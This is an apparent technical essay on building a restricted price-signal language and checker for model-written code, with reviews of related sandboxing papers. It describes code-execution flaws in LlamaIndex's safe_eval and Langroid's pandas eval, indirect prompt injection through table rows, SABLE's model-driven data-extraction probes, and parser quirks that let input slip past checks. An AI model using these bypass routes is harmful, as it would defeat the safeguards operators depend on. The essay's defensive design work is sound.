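In the price language, `mean` does the job of a listener. It needs earlier prices, so trusted code stores the price history and the program only specifies how many days to average.

The language has two types. A Series holds one number for each trading day, or a marker for a day with no value. A Count is a positive whole number that appears in the program as digits. The host runs a program separately for each share and compares the results across shares afterwards. This is the whole grammar:

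```
program    = expression
expression = field | count | call
field      = "close" | "volume"
call       = operation "(" expression { "," expression } ")"
operation  = "returns" | "mean" | "std" | "lag" | "divide"
count      = nonzero { digit }
nonzero    = "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5" | "6" | "7" | "8" | "9"
digit      = "0" | nonzero
```

A vertical bar separates alternatives, and curly brackets enclose something that can occur any number of times, including none. Spaces between symbols have no effect. The signatures add the types, and the right-hand column gives the value on day t:

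| Signature | Value on day t |
|---|---|
| `close : Series` | The closing price |
| `volume : Series` | The number of shares traded |
| `returns(x: Series) -> Series` | `x[t] / x[t-1] - 1`, the change since the previous day as a fraction |
| `mean(x: Series, n: Count) -> Series` | The average of the n values ending with `x[t]` |
| `std(x: Series, n: Count) -> Series` | The standard deviation of the same n values, which measures how widely they vary |
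| `lag(x: Series, n: Count) -> Series` | `x[t-n]`, the value n trading days earlier |
| `divide(x: Series, y: Series) -> Series` | `x[t] / y[t]` |

The evaluator computes `std` as the sample standard deviation of the n values, dividing by n − 1. If an operation needs a value that is missing or from before the start of the data, its result for that day is also missing. A complete program must produce a Series.

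The following program uses most of the language:

```
divide(mean(returns(close), 5), std(returns(close), 20))
```

It divides a share's average daily return over the last five trading days by the standard deviation of its daily returns over the last twenty. A share that rose by an average of 0.4% a day scores 0.4 if the standard deviation is 1%, and 0.2 if it is 2%, so steady rises score higher than erratic ones. Twenty daily returns require 21 closing prices, so the first result appears on the 21st day of data.

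Type checking starts with the innermost call. `close` is a Series, so `returns(close)` is a Series. Both `mean` and `std` accept a Series and a Count and return a Series. `divide` accepts their results and returns a Series, so the program's result is a Series.

The grammar and the types exclude different programs. *Alpha Discovery via Grammar-Guided Learning and Search* (2026), on the automatic discovery of trading signals, describes a signal language as a series of nested sets: all sequences of symbols, those that fit the grammar, those that also make sense, and those that are also short enough. In the price language, `mean(close` breaks the grammar because it lacks a closing bracket. `mean(20, close)` and `5` both fit the grammar, but the types exclude them. A program with ten thousand calls can satisfy both the grammar and the types, so only a limit on length would exclude it.

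No operation returns a Count, so a program cannot calculate the length of a window from the data. Every window length therefore appears in the program's text, and the host can work out from the text how much history the program needs before running it. The grammar also has no minus sign, so a program cannot use a negative lag to fetch a future price.

The language also has no arithmetic symbols, so the checker can treat every calculation as a function call. The analyst's original line, `close / mean(close, 20) - 1`, becomes `divide(close, mean(close, 20))`. The language has no subtraction, but the analyst only wanted to rank the shares, and subtracting 1 from every share's number does not change their order. If someone later needs the difference between two signals, the designers will have to add an operation for it.

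### The worst permitted arguments

A program can pass the type check and still do harm, so for each operation the designers have to look for harmful arguments that its signature allows.

| Operation | Troublesome arguments | What the operation should do |
|---|---|---|
| `returns(x)` | `volume`, when nobody traded the share on the previous day | Return a missing value, because the formula divides by zero |
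| `mean(x, n)` | A Count of several billion | Compare n with the length of the history first, and return only missing values if n is longer |
| `std(x, n)` | A Count of 1 | Return only missing values, because n − 1 is zero |
| `lag(x, n)` | A Count longer than the history | Return only missing values, and never wrap round to the other end of the data |
| `divide(x, y)` | A y that is zero or nearly zero | Return a missing value |

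Whether `lag` gives correct results depends on how the designers implement it. Some shift functions in numerical software move the values that fall off one end of a column to the other end, so an early date would receive a late price. The results would then be wrong even though the signature was correct.

Division needs the most thought. Suppose trading in a share stops for a month and its price stays the same. Its returns are all zero, so their standard deviation should also be zero, but some methods of computing it leave a tiny rounding error. The example program would then divide by a number close to zero and could put an ordinary share at the top of the ranking.

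*CosmosAlpha* (Wang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) presents a signal language much like this one, in which division returns a missing value whenever the divisor is within 10⁻¹² of zero. The price language can adopt the same rule, but the effect of a fixed threshold depends on the units. Dividing a price by a volume twice can easily give a legitimate number below 10⁻¹², and if a program then divided by that number, the rule would replace a valid result with a missing value.

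Wang and colleagues also handle missing data differently, in that their rolling operations return a value if at least two thirds of the values in the window are present. In the price language, one missing price makes `mean(close, 20)` missing for twenty days. The two-thirds rule keeps more of the data, but the price language's rule is simpler to test and guarantees that every average covers the full number of days specified. Either is acceptable if the operation's documentation states it, since an analyst who doesn't know the rule may misread the results.

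Finally, every operation has to be pure, and no type signature in the table above would reveal one that altered the shared price table.

### Permitting a whole library

Designers may put a whole library such as pandas on the allowlist because it already has functions for averages, standard deviations and lags. LlamaIndex did this in a component that answers questions about tables. The model writes Python, and two functions, safe_eval and safe_exec, run it after checking its contents. According to *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024), an advisory from the AI security company HiddenLayer, the check lets programs import nine modules: math, time, datetime, pandas, scipy, numpy, matplotlib, plotly and seaborn.

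Each of the list's nine entries permits every function in a module. Pandas can read and write files anywhere the process has access. It can also load saved Python objects from a web address, and loading them can run code. The allowlist therefore restored the abilities that the check was meant to remove. The component was also open to indirect prompt injection because it included the first rows of the table in the model's instructions.

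HiddenLayer rated the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10 and reported it on 6 June 2024. LlamaIndex replied the same day that the component belonged to an experimental package, that its security policy excluded such packages from CVE entries, and that its documentation warned users to take precautions. LlamaIndex still documents the component in its reference pages and includes instructions for installing it from the experimental package. A careful developer can learn of the risk from the warnings, but the word "safe" in a function's name suggests that there is none.

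Pandas is too large for anyone to carry out the fourth step, finding the worst permitted arguments. It has hundreds of functions, many with optional arguments that change what they do, and a new version can add more without any change to the allowlist. Even the math module needs some care, because a large enough argument to its factorial function will keep a processor busy for a very long time.

Designers can still use pandas inside an operation. The trusted code for `mean` can call a single pandas function, with every optional argument fixed in advance, and pass it only the Series and the Count. The generated program cannot refer to pandas or reach any other part of it. A reviewer then has to examine only one function with known settings.

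Listing individual functions is also not enough if one of them interprets text as code. Langroid, another framework for building applications on language models, used pandas' own version of eval in a component that answered questions about tables. Debian's *CVE-2025-46724* records that this could allow code injection in versions before 0.53.15. Version 0.53.15 cleans the input by default to stop the most common attacks and adds warnings to the documentation. This is another filter in front of an eval, like the ones around numexpr. The price language avoids the problem because it has no text type, so no operation can receive text to interpret.

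### Checking arguments as well as names

Circuit design needs more than five operations. In *SABLE*, Li and Kim (2026) connected cloud language models to commercial software for designing analog circuits. The models had to choose sizes and other values for a circuit's components without seeing the chip manufacturer's confidential data. In each round, the model returned a structured list of new values, trusted code checked and applied them, and a simulator measured the circuit.

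The design software's scripting language can do far more than this task requires. SABLE permits 28 commands from it. Twenty-five are wrappers that Li and Kim wrote, each exposing a narrow function such as setting a parameter or running a simulation. The other three are older names kept for compatibility.

SABLE also checks the commands' arguments. A variable's name must be on the project's list. Its value must be a single number with an optional letter for scale, so `500u` (500 millionths) is acceptable but a number with a unit or a formula is not. SABLE also rejects calls to other functions anywhere in the arguments, with one exception for building a list. Without this check, a model could get around the list of 28 permitted commands by putting a forbidden command inside an argument to a permitted one.

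These checks don't limit the size of the number. For one of the two test circuits, an oscillator, the specification gives a range for each of the eight variables that the model may change. For the other, an amplifier, it lists nineteen variables without ranges, so the number format seems to be the main limit. An absurd value would probably waste a simulation, which may be acceptable, but absurd values would not be acceptable in a system that controlled real equipment.

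The choice of variables also makes the score harder to manipulate. The circuit must work at several supply voltages, which trusted code sets, so a model cannot make the test easier by changing them. The amplifier's test signals are fixed for the same reason. Trusted code also recalculates every measurement and determines whether the circuit passes. In the cache experiment, by contrast, policies reported their own memory use, and the simulator accepted those figures without checking them.

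Trusted scoring code can still leave part of a specification unchecked. When Li and Kim switched off SABLE's measurement of the oscillator over a range of control voltages, a run reported success in two rounds, where the full system had taken three. The evaluation had dropped that part of the specification without warning. SABLE now records with each result which measurements the evaluation included.

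Results need an allowlist too, because a command can reveal information as well as change something. For each component, SABLE returns only values from a list of 20 named quantities, such as voltages and currents. Error messages are free text and cannot be restricted to such a list, so a filter removes anything that looks like a file path or a confidential name. Li and Kim say this filter is a best effort and can miss a name that matches none of its patterns. They rely mainly on the allowlists for protection.

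Li and Kim tested the boundary with eight fixed probes, two readings of real circuits and ten sessions in which another language model tried to extract confidential data over eight turns. No protected data reached the model under test, but the tests were few, and they recognised a leak only if it matched a known pattern or a marker that the researchers had planted. Checking one command at a time also leaves a gap, because someone who collected enough voltages and currents might be able to work out the characteristics of the manufacturer's components, even though each reading reveals little. Li and Kim do not claim to prevent this. Designers should therefore consider what the worst arguments could do over many calls to an operation, as well as in a single call.

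The 28 commands were enough for useful work. Seven of eleven language models completed the oscillator task, and four completed the harder amplifier task. Each model tried each task only once, so the results are better evidence that the tasks were possible than of which model is best.

### How many operations to supply

The price language is small compared with others of its kind. CosmosAlpha's language has nine fields, 26 operations and windows of 5, 10 or 20 days. *Adjustment-Anchor Dependence in Formulaic Alpha Languages* (2026) uses six fields, 36 operations, a fixed set of numerical constants and windows of 10 to 50 days. Programs can have at most 32 calls in CosmosAlpha and at most 20 symbols in the other language.

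A larger set of operations lets the model express more signals, but the number of possible programs grows quickly. Suppose the price language allowed only windows of 5, 10 and 20 days. There would be 24 different programs with one call and about 1.6 million with five calls, the length of the example program. Adding one more operation with the same signature as `mean` would raise the number of five-call programs to about 4.1 million. Many of these programs compute the same thing or nothing of interest, and a search has to get through them to find the good ones.

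Some of CosmosAlpha's operations are shortcuts for combinations of others. For example, one subtracts a past value from the current one, which a program could also do with the delay and subtraction operations. A shortcut adds trusted code without making any new signals possible, but it shortens programs, which matters when the language limits their length. Designers can leave shortcuts out at first and add them when models or analysts keep writing the same combination. Removing `returns` from the price language would make some signals impossible to write, because `divide` and `lag` can compute the ratio of the current price to a past one, but no other operation can subtract 1 from it.

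CosmosAlpha also contains data that programs cannot refer to directly. One operation compares a share with others in the same industry. Wang and colleagues let this operation look up each share's industry internally instead of adding the industry code as a field. They also kept the next day's return, which the scoring code uses to judge each signal, out of the language entirely. Before adding a field, a designer can ask whether programs need the data itself or only the result of an operation that uses it.

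## Parsing and checking a program before it runs

The checker enforces the price language's grammar and signatures, which define the acceptable programs. It takes text from the model and returns either an error or a typed tree, in which every node belongs to the price language and is labeled with its type.

### The checking algorithm

The pseudocode below uses two fixed tables. FIELDS holds `close` and `volume`, and OPERATIONS holds the five operations with their signatures.

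```
check(text):
    if text has more than 500 characters:    reject "too_long"
    tree = parse(text)                       # if this fails: reject "syntax"
    program = convert(tree)
    if program.type is not Series:           reject "wrong_type"
    if program has over 12 levels
       or over 64 nodes:                     reject "too_big"
    return program

convert(node):
    if node is a plain name:
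        if name is not in FIELDS:            reject "unknown_field"
        return Field(name, type Series)
    if node is a whole number above zero:
        return Number(value, type Count)
    if node is a call to a plain name:
        if name is not in OPERATIONS:        reject "unknown_operation"
        if the call has the wrong number of
           arguments, or any other part:     reject "wrong_arguments"
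        arguments = convert(each argument)
        if their types do not match
           the signature:                    reject "wrong_type"
        return Call(name, arguments, type from the signature)
    reject "not_in_language"
```

The length check comes before parsing because, according to Python's documentation, a large or complex enough string can crash the interpreter while it builds a syntax tree. Such a crash ends the whole process, so the checker cannot catch it and return an error. `literal_eval` has the same weakness. In the price language, a limit of 500 characters leaves room for about seventy nested calls, far more than a sensible signal needs.

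Next, `convert` goes through the parser's tree and builds a new tree from the price language's three kinds of node. It has a case for each kind, and its last line rejects everything else. Each case copies only the parts it has checked.

The tables define every name a program can use. Looking up the model's chosen names in a Python module of operations instead would also expose every helper function in the module and every library it imports, and the allowlist would grow whenever someone added a function or import to the file.

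`convert` finishes a call's arguments before the call itself, so it works out types from the bottom of the tree up and only has to compare each argument's type with one entry in a signature. The host should also reject the program if the checker hits an internal error at any stage.

The limits on levels and nodes are checked last because both are easier to count in the new tree, and the length limit has already protected the earlier steps. In many languages, the node count is a poor guide to running time. Asteval's developers give the example of `5**5**5`, which takes Python less than a millisecond, and `9**9**9`, which may take over an hour although its tree has the same shape. They conclude that nobody can predict running time from a program's text. The price language has no loops or powers, so each node runs once, and the node count limits the work as long as no operation is very slow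 for some arguments.

### Why the evaluator never sees the text

A checker could instead just accept or reject the program and leave the host to run the original text. The guarantee would then depend on two pieces of software reading the text in the same way, which they may not do. Python's parser, for example, converts some unusual Unicode letters to their plain equivalents, so a check on the raw text can find a different name from the one the parser produces. Code that runs between the checker and the host can also change the text by trimming it, decoding it or pasting it into a template. One of the n8n flaws came from evaluating the same text twice.

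Passing the checked tree to the evaluator removes this problem and also makes gaps in the checker less dangerous. If the developers forget to check some unusual part of a function call and Python then runs the text, the overlooked part runs too. The typed tree has no place for that part, so the evaluator never receives it. The program may compute something its author didn't intend, but it gains no new abilities.

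The evaluator can enforce this rule by accepting only Field, Number and Call nodes and raising an error if it receives a string. When the host loads programs it has stored as text, such as the best signals from an earlier search, it has to run the checker on them again because the operations may have changed since the last check.

### One program accepted

This is the typed tree for the program that divides average return by standard deviation, `divide(mean(returns(close), 5), std(returns(close), 20))`. The numbers give the order in which `convert` finishes each node.

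```
9  divide : Series
4  ├── mean : Series
2  │   ├── returns : Series
1  │   │   └── close : Series
3  │   └── 5 : Count
8  └── std : Series
6      ├── returns : Series
5      │   └── close : Series
7      └── 20 : Count
```

The types follow from the signatures, as before. The whole program has type Series and contains nine nodes in four levels. The longest path is `divide`, `mean`, `returns`, `close`. The checker accepts the program.

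Python's parser builds a larger tree for the same line, with fourteen nodes, not counting its wrapper and other bookkeeping. The five extra nodes are the names of the five functions. Python gives the function in a call its own node because it can be any expression, including an attribute of an object or the result of another call. `convert` therefore accepts only calls to a plain name.

### Three programs rejected

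A rejected program usually goes back to the model for another attempt, so the error should identify what to change. In the errors below, `start` and `end` mark the faulty text, counting characters from zero.

```
mean(5, close)
    {"error": "wrong_type", "start": 5, "end": 6,
     "operation": "mean", "argument": 1,
     "expected": "Series", "found": "Count"}

median(close, 20)
    {"error": "unknown_operation", "start": 0, "end": 6,
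     "found": "median",
     "allowed": ["returns", "mean", "std", "lag", "divide"]}

mean(close.values, 5)
    {"error": "not_in_language", "start": 5, "end": 17,
     "construct": "attribute access"}
```

The first program has its arguments in the wrong order, so both have the wrong type. The checker stops at the first mismatch, which is enough to show the model its mistake.

The second program calls an operation that doesn't exist. The list of permitted operations helps the model, but may also lead it to replace `median` with `mean` and return a valid program that answers a different question. The host should show the analyst the final program, or at least report that the first version tried to compute a median.

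The third is the sort of line that models pick up from pandas, where `values` gives the numbers inside a column. The checker rejects it even though it is harmless, because `convert` has no case for attribute access. Asteval allows attribute access, so it has to block unsafe attributes by name. It forbids every attribute whose name begins and ends with two underscores, plus nine others, and its developers say they cannot guarantee that the list is complete.

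Errors should contain only fixed codes, positions and names from the language. Python's error reports include file paths and lines of the host's code, which neither the model nor an outsider steering it needs to see. *SpatialClaw* (Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about images and video by writing Python. Its software cuts each error report down to the error's type, its message and the line that failed. It also replaces model replies that don't follow the required format with a short note in the conversation naming the problem, partly so that the model won't imitate its own mistake. The price tool's errors do something similar by giving the position of the faulty code without repeating it.

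The type check misses some mistakes. It accepts `divide(close, volume)`, which divides a price by a number of shares and may be meaningless. Separate types for prices and volumes would catch this, but would also reject signals that combine the two on purpose. Cho and colleagues use finer types for a similar risk. Their agent might combine an object's outline from one video frame with distances measured in another, and the arithmetic would work but give a wrong answer. Each result therefore carries its frame numbers, and the software raises an error if the program combines results from different frames while running.

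### Writing a parser or reusing Python's

The pseudocode doesn't specify where `parse` comes from. Using Python's parser saves work and avoids mistakes. Asteval first used its own grammar, written with pyparsing, a library for building parsers, but its developers found this error-prone and hard to maintain. Switching to Python's ast module eliminated whole categories of error, because any valid Python expression now parsed correctly.

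In return, the checker has to deal with everything that Python's parser accepts. Most of it falls through to the last line of `convert`, but some unwanted input looks almost like the price language:

- `mean(close, True)` contains no whole number, but Python classes True as a kind of whole number equal to 1, so a loose test lets it through.
- `mean(close, 0x14)` contains the number 20 in hexadecimal notation. The parser converts it before `convert` sees it, so the checker accepts a program that the published grammar excludes.
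- `mean(close, 5, n=20)` has a named argument, which Python stores separately from the others. If `convert` read only the ordinary arguments, it would drop the last one without warning and average over five days. The pseudocode rejects calls with "any other part" for this reason.

Python's documentation warns that the abstract syntax may change with every release, and an allowlist that rejects new kinds of node won't catch every change. RestrictedPython, a package that limits what Python code can do, rejects unfamiliar kinds of node by default. However, its *Changes from Python 3.14 to Python 3.15* explains that the lazy imports added in Python 3.15 are ordinary import nodes with one additional field, so the default rejection doesn't apply to them. The same release makes the value in a dictionary comprehension node optional, which could break a checker that expects it always to be there.

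The price language rejects imports and dictionaries, so neither change affects it, but a new field on function calls could. Each node class in Python's ast module lists its fields, so when the price tool starts, it can compare the fields of the node classes it accepts with those its developers expected, and refuse to run if they differ.

The alternative is a parser for the price language alone. It reads from left to right and has three choices at each point. Digits make a Count, a name followed by an opening bracket starts a call, and any other name is a field. Anything else is an error, so `mean(close.values, 5)` fails at the dot and `0x14` fails at the x. The parser can count nesting levels as it reads and stop at the thirteenth. New versions of Python don't change the language it accepts. The whole parser takes perhaps fifty lines of code.

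A separate parser is the better choice for the price language. Handwritten parsers tend to get the order of arithmetic wrong, as in `2 + 3 * 4`, but this language has no arithmetic symbols. If its designers later add `+` and `/`, reusing Python's parser becomes more attractive, with the length limit applied before parsing. Python's parser would preferably run in an isolated process, so that a crash doesn't take down the price tool.

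### Programs written as JSON

The model could also return the tree itself, in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```
["divide", ["mean", ["returns", "close"], 5], ["std", ["returns", "close"], 20]]
```

Each list is a call whose first item is the operation's name. Almost every programming language has a JSON parser, so nobody has to write one. The parser can produce only lists, text, numbers and a few other simple values, so `convert` never receives an import or an attribute. JSON also works well with model services that can force output into a given structure.

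A program written as JSON still needs all the checker's other steps. JSON can nest deeply enough to exhaust a parser's stack, its numbers may have fractions, and Python's parser turns `true` into the same `True` as before. If the format labels its parts, with names such as "operation" and "arguments", the same label may occur twice. Python's parser then keeps the second value, while some other parsers keep the first, so two components can get different programs from the same text.

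JSON is harder for people to read than the ordinary notation, and it is longer, taking 80 characters for the running example instead of 56. But the host can print any accepted tree in the ordinary notation for the analyst, so readability matters less than which form the model handles better.

Cho and colleagues tested one model, Gemma 4 31B, with three ways of using the same image tools and averaged its scores over twenty benchmarks. It scored 59.9 when it wrote Python a piece at a time and saw each result, 56.7 when it called the tools through JSON, and 55.2 when it had to write one complete program in advance. Without tools it scored 53.4.

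The JSON version allowed one tool call per step, and its arguments could only be fixed values or the names of earlier results, so calls could not be nested. For over half of the questions that step-by-step Python got right and JSON got wrong, a second model attributed the difference to Python's ability to combine several calls in one program. The price tool's JSON trees can nest, so they mostly avoid this disadvantage. But the price tool requires a complete program in advance, as the lowest-scoring version did, and seeing intermediate results seems to have helped more than the choice of notation.

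### STELP, a configurable checker for Python

The price language is small enough for its designers to check everything before a program runs. In *STELP*, Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) applied an allowlist to a much larger language, Python. They built STELP at the bank Capital One to run code written by language models in systems where no person reviews it.

A user configures STELP with a "safe grammar", which lists the permitted kinds of syntax node, along with the permitted built-in functions, libraries and external tools. STELP parses the program, checks the tree against the configuration and then executes it node by node, with time limits and retries for calls to external tools. Some checks happen only during execution. In one of Shinde and colleagues' examples, a model's plan searches Wikipedia, adds to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP blocks the plan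 when it reaches the forbidden line, presumably after the database has changed. The price language avoids partly executed programs because its checker approves the whole tree before the evaluator starts.

To test safety, Shinde and colleagues started with HumanEval, a public set of 164 short programming problems with solutions. They had Llama 3.3 70B add faults to the solutions, using twelve types from MITRE's catalogue, such as code injection, endless loops and file access. People then removed flawed or irrelevant samples, leaving 634 programs, of which 470 were unsafe and 164 safe. As a baseline, they used CodeShield, Meta's tool for finding insecure code by searching for known patterns.

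| | STELP | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe programs blocked | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Share of safe programs allowed | 0.981 | 0.93 |

STELP therefore blocked all 470 unsafe programs and only three of the safe ones. Its reasons for blocking the 470 are more informative than the total:

| Reason | Programs |
|---|---|
| Function not on the list | 311 |
| Loop with no exit condition (`while True`) | 70 |
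| Ordinary run-time error, such as a wrong type | 30 |
| Library not on the list | 22 |
| Time limit | 19 |
| Calls nested too deeply | 11 |
| Syntax node not on the list | 5 |
| Loops nested too deeply | 2 |

The list of functions blocked two thirds of the programs, and the list of syntax nodes blocked about one in a hundred. A checker for any large language will probably show a similar split, because most harmful Python looks like a normal function call. The thirty programs that ended in run-time errors are doubtful successes, since ordinary Python would probably have stopped them too.

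The perfect score depends heavily on how Shinde and colleagues set up the test. They wrote the configuration by hand as the smallest set of permissions that let the safe samples run, then measured the allow rate on those same samples. The configuration permits 25 built-in functions and eight libraries. A legitimate program that needed any other library would fail, and the 0.981 does not measure how often that would happen. A fairer test would build the configuration from half of the safe programs and measure the allow rate on the other half.

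CodeShield had no such advantage, because users cannot give it an allowlist. The choice of faults also put it at a disadvantage, as Shinde and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only two of the twelve types, which make up 80 of the 470 programs. It blocked about 320, so its patterns must have caught many of the others incidentally.

The faults were also fairly conspicuous. The instructions to Llama included an example of each type and asked for explanatory comments in the injected code. Even for faults like these, finding no misses in 470 programs is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.6%. Nobody tried to write programs specifically to get past STELP, and its configuration may offer openings because it permits attribute access and whole libraries, the two features that let code get past several earlier interpreters and allowlists. The results are good evidence that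 an allowlist fitted to a known task stops careless and obviously harmful code with little disruption, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it would stop a determined attacker.

STELP adds little delay to most programs. On 262 samples from another public collection, it added a median of 0.19 milliseconds compared with Python's exec. The mean was 4.93 milliseconds and the maximum was 520, so a few programs accounted for most of the delay. Loops slowed down the most because STELP repeats its checks on every pass. In a separate test of 361 programs that fitted the configuration, the output always matched the expected result.

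When STELP blocks a program, it sends the error and the broken rule to a language model, which explains the problem in plain English. The model that writes the code then tries again. Llama 3.3 70B repaired 90.2% of the samples in fewer than two retries, while 8% took more than ten. Shinde and colleagues attribute the slow cases to the model's difficulty with the task rather than to poor feedback. The high rate is encouraging, but the samples were working solutions with a fault added, so deleting the fault would often be enough. Repair may be harder when a model has misunderstood the task and has no working version to go back to.

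For the price tool, this suggests allowing two or three attempts and then reporting the failure to the analyst. Further attempts would rarely help, and each error message gives a hostile user a little more information about what the checker accepts.

### Checkers that ban listed symbols

Many systems still check model-written Python against a list of forbidden symbols. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) had a coding agent improve harnesses, the programs that write a language model's prompts and interpret its answers. Before each new harness ran, AST-Guard searched its syntax tree for forbidden function calls, attributes and imports, such as modules that start other programs or open network connections. It allowed anything not on its lists if the code had the required overall structure.

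Mukherjee and Tanjim took `eval` off the forbidden list for mathematics problems so that harnesses could calculate expressions. The LoLLMs calculator also used `eval` to calculate expressions. A function like `evaluate` would have done this without allowing `eval`.

MoMHa's harnesses score a perfect 1.00 for code safety in all seventeen areas that Mukherjee and Tanjim tested. They note that this follows from the design, because the score counts the same checks that AST-Guard applies, and a harness that fails any of them is rejected before scoring. The score therefore confirms that the guard was on, but doesn't measure how dangerous the programs were. An earlier system without the guard averaged 0.62 in the seven areas where it searched for harnesses. That average doesn't measure danger either, because it includes two areas where the system scored zero because its programs weren't valid Python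 and couldn't be parsed.

Cho and colleagues also ban a list of operations, including file access, network access and functions that run text as code. Their tree check can miss a method that writes a file, because the call looks like any other method call. A second check therefore searches the program's text for another list of names, such as `.save` and `.to_csv`.

However, their agent would lose a lot under a small restricted language, because it writes its own geometry code for each question. In a test with a smaller model, removing the agent's ready-made helper functions for geometry and similar tasks lowered the average score only from 56.9 to 56.4. No designer could list in advance all the calculations it might invent. For such an agent, a ban list is useful for catching accidents early and for telling the model why its code was refused, but protection against deliberate harm has to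 come from isolation.

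## Getting a model to write valid and varied programs

The checker accepts only the price language, which is not in any model's training data, whereas Python is common there, including pandas code for this kind of calculation. A model asked for a five-day average may well write `close.rolling(5).mean()`, the usual pandas form, which the checker will reject. Builders can describe the language in the prompt, restrict the model's choices as it writes, and return errors for it to fix. If the price tool also searches for new signals, the valid programs must differ from one another, which is a separate problem.

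### How well models write rare languages

Models make more mistakes in languages that are rare in their training data. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of several models on difficult programming tasks. The share of Rust programs that failed to compile was 18% for OpenAI's o1-mini, 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer, it was 40 to 60% for every model. Current models probably do better, since these three date from 2024 and early 2025. Rarity may not be the only cause, because OCaml and Haskell also have strict compilers that reject many carelessly written programs.

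The price language is rarer than Haskell, but it is so small that a prompt can hold all of it:

```
Write one expression in the language below. It is not Python.

Fields:      close, volume
Operations:  returns(x)     change since the previous day
             mean(x, n)     average of the last n values
             std(x, n)      standard deviation of the last n values
             lag(x, n)      value n trading days earlier
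             divide(x, y)   x divided by y

x and y are fields or calls. n is a whole number above zero, in digits.
There are no dots, no named arguments and no symbols such as + or /.

Example: divide(close, mean(close, 20))

If the request needs anything else, reply: unsupported
```

The last line lets the model decline a request that the language cannot express, such as one for a median. The host looks for the word `unsupported` before it calls the checker, and notifies the analyst if it finds it.

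In CosmosAlpha, Wang and colleagues generate this part of the prompt from the same catalog of fields and operations that their validator uses, so the two cannot differ. Their instructions also warn against mistakes a model is likely to make, such as using arithmetic symbols, attributes, named arguments or ordinary Python. They split the work into separate requests. The model first states a hypothesis about share prices, then designs a signal in words or mathematics, and then translates the design into the signal language. It may not write code while designing or change the design while translating, which makes it easier to tell whether a poor signal came from a poor idea or a poor translation. Wang and colleagues kept the prompts fixed when they tested variations of their system, so their results do not show how much each instruction helps.

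A worked example shows nesting and argument order more directly than a grammar does. Mündler and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding relevant programs to the prompt improved results even when the decoder already enforced the language's rules. However, a model may copy the example's structure, which matters little for a single question but could reduce the variety of programs in a search. A builder can test this by running a few dozen typical requests with and without the example, then comparing the rejection rates and the programs' structures.

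### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Constrained decoding checks each token before adding it to the program:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. The decoder draws one token at random according to those probabilities.
3. A completion engine works out whether any valid program begins with the text so far plus that token.
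4. If none does, the decoder sets the token's probability to zero and draws again. Otherwise it adds the token to the text.
5. The decoder accepts the marker that ends the text only when the text is already a complete program.

Many implementations test the whole vocabulary first and mask every token that fails, hence the term "grammar mask". This permits the same programs as drawing a token and then checking it, but the time taken can differ greatly. When Mündler and colleagues masked the whole vocabulary using their slow type analysis, every task ran past the five-minute limit. Drawing first was much faster because the first token drawn was valid 99.4% of the time, even with the smallest model they used. Their method still added 39% to the typical generation time on one set of problems and 52% on another.

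The checker cannot also serve as the completion engine, because it checks only whole programs. It would reject `divide(mean(` as a syntax error, even though the running example begins that way. The completion engine has to be separate software that follows the same rules.

The table below shows two masks applied to the running example, `divide(mean(returns(close), 5), std(returns(close), 20))`. The grammar mask uses the price language's published grammar, and the type-aware mask also uses the signatures.

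| Text so far | Proposed next | Grammar mask | Type-aware mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `divide(` | `median` | Rejects: no such operation | Rejects |
| `divide(mean(` | `5` | Accepts | Rejects: `mean` needs a Series first |
| `divide(mean(returns(close` | `.` | Rejects: no dot in the language | Rejects |
| `divide(mean(returns(close)` | `)` | Accepts | Rejects: `mean` still needs a Count |
| `divide(mean(returns(close), ` | `-5` | Rejects: no minus sign | Rejects |
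| `divide(mean(returns(close), ` | `volume` | Accepts | Rejects: `mean` needs a Count here |
| `divide(mean(returns(close), 5), ` | `20` | Accepts | Rejects: `divide` needs a second Series |
| `divide(mean(returns(close), 5), ` | `std` | Accepts | Accepts |

For a language like TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, a type-aware mask is hard to build. Programs define their own names and types, and the engine has to work out whether a half-written expression can still become a value of the required type. The price language has only two types and five operations, so its designers can write the signatures into the grammar:

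```
program = series
series  = "close" | "volume"
        | "returns" "(" series ")"
        | "mean"    "(" series "," count ")"
        | "std"     "(" series "," count ")"
        | "lag"     "(" series "," count ")"
        | "divide"  "(" series "," series ")"
```

With `count` defined as before, this grammar generates only correctly typed programs, so ordinary grammar-masking software can enforce types too. The grammar does not limit program size.

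A mask can also turn an obvious mistake into a valid program that computes the wrong thing. If the model starts to write `close.rolling(5).mean()`, the mask forbids the dot after `close`. Because `close` is already a complete program and nothing else can follow it, the model has to stop, and the analyst gets the closing price instead of an average. If the model starts to write `median`, the only operation it can complete after `me` is `mean`. Without the mask, the checker would have caught both mistakes. The mask should permit the reply `unsupported`, but the model has to choose it at the start, so the prompt still has to explain the language.

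### Fewer compiler errors, and sometimes worse programs

Mündler and colleagues tested type-aware decoding on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems. They used six openly available models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. When the models wrote solutions from scratch, type constraints reduced the number of programs that failed to compile by an average of 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Fixing every syntax error would have reduced that number by only 9% and 5%, because most of the errors were type errors.

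A program that compiles can still solve the wrong problem, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by about 3.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same six models and got the opposite result. Programs generated without constraints passed their tests significantly more often in 22 of 24 combinations of model, benchmark and randomness setting, and the other two showed no significant difference. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without constraints and 72.3% with them.

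Mündler and colleagues' engine supports only part of TypeScript, so they first generated programs without constraints, kept those that compiled, and used constrained decoding only to regenerate the rest. Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program from the start, so the engine could also block programs that would have compiled. It would have rejected 982 of 4,231 compilable HumanEval programs that the smallest model had written without constraints.

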